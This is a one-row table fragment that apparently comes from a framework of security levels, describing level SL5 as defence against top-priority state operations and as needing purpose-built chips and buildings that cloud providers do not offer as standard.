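| SL5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | Purpose-built chips and buildings, which neither group of clouds offers as standard |
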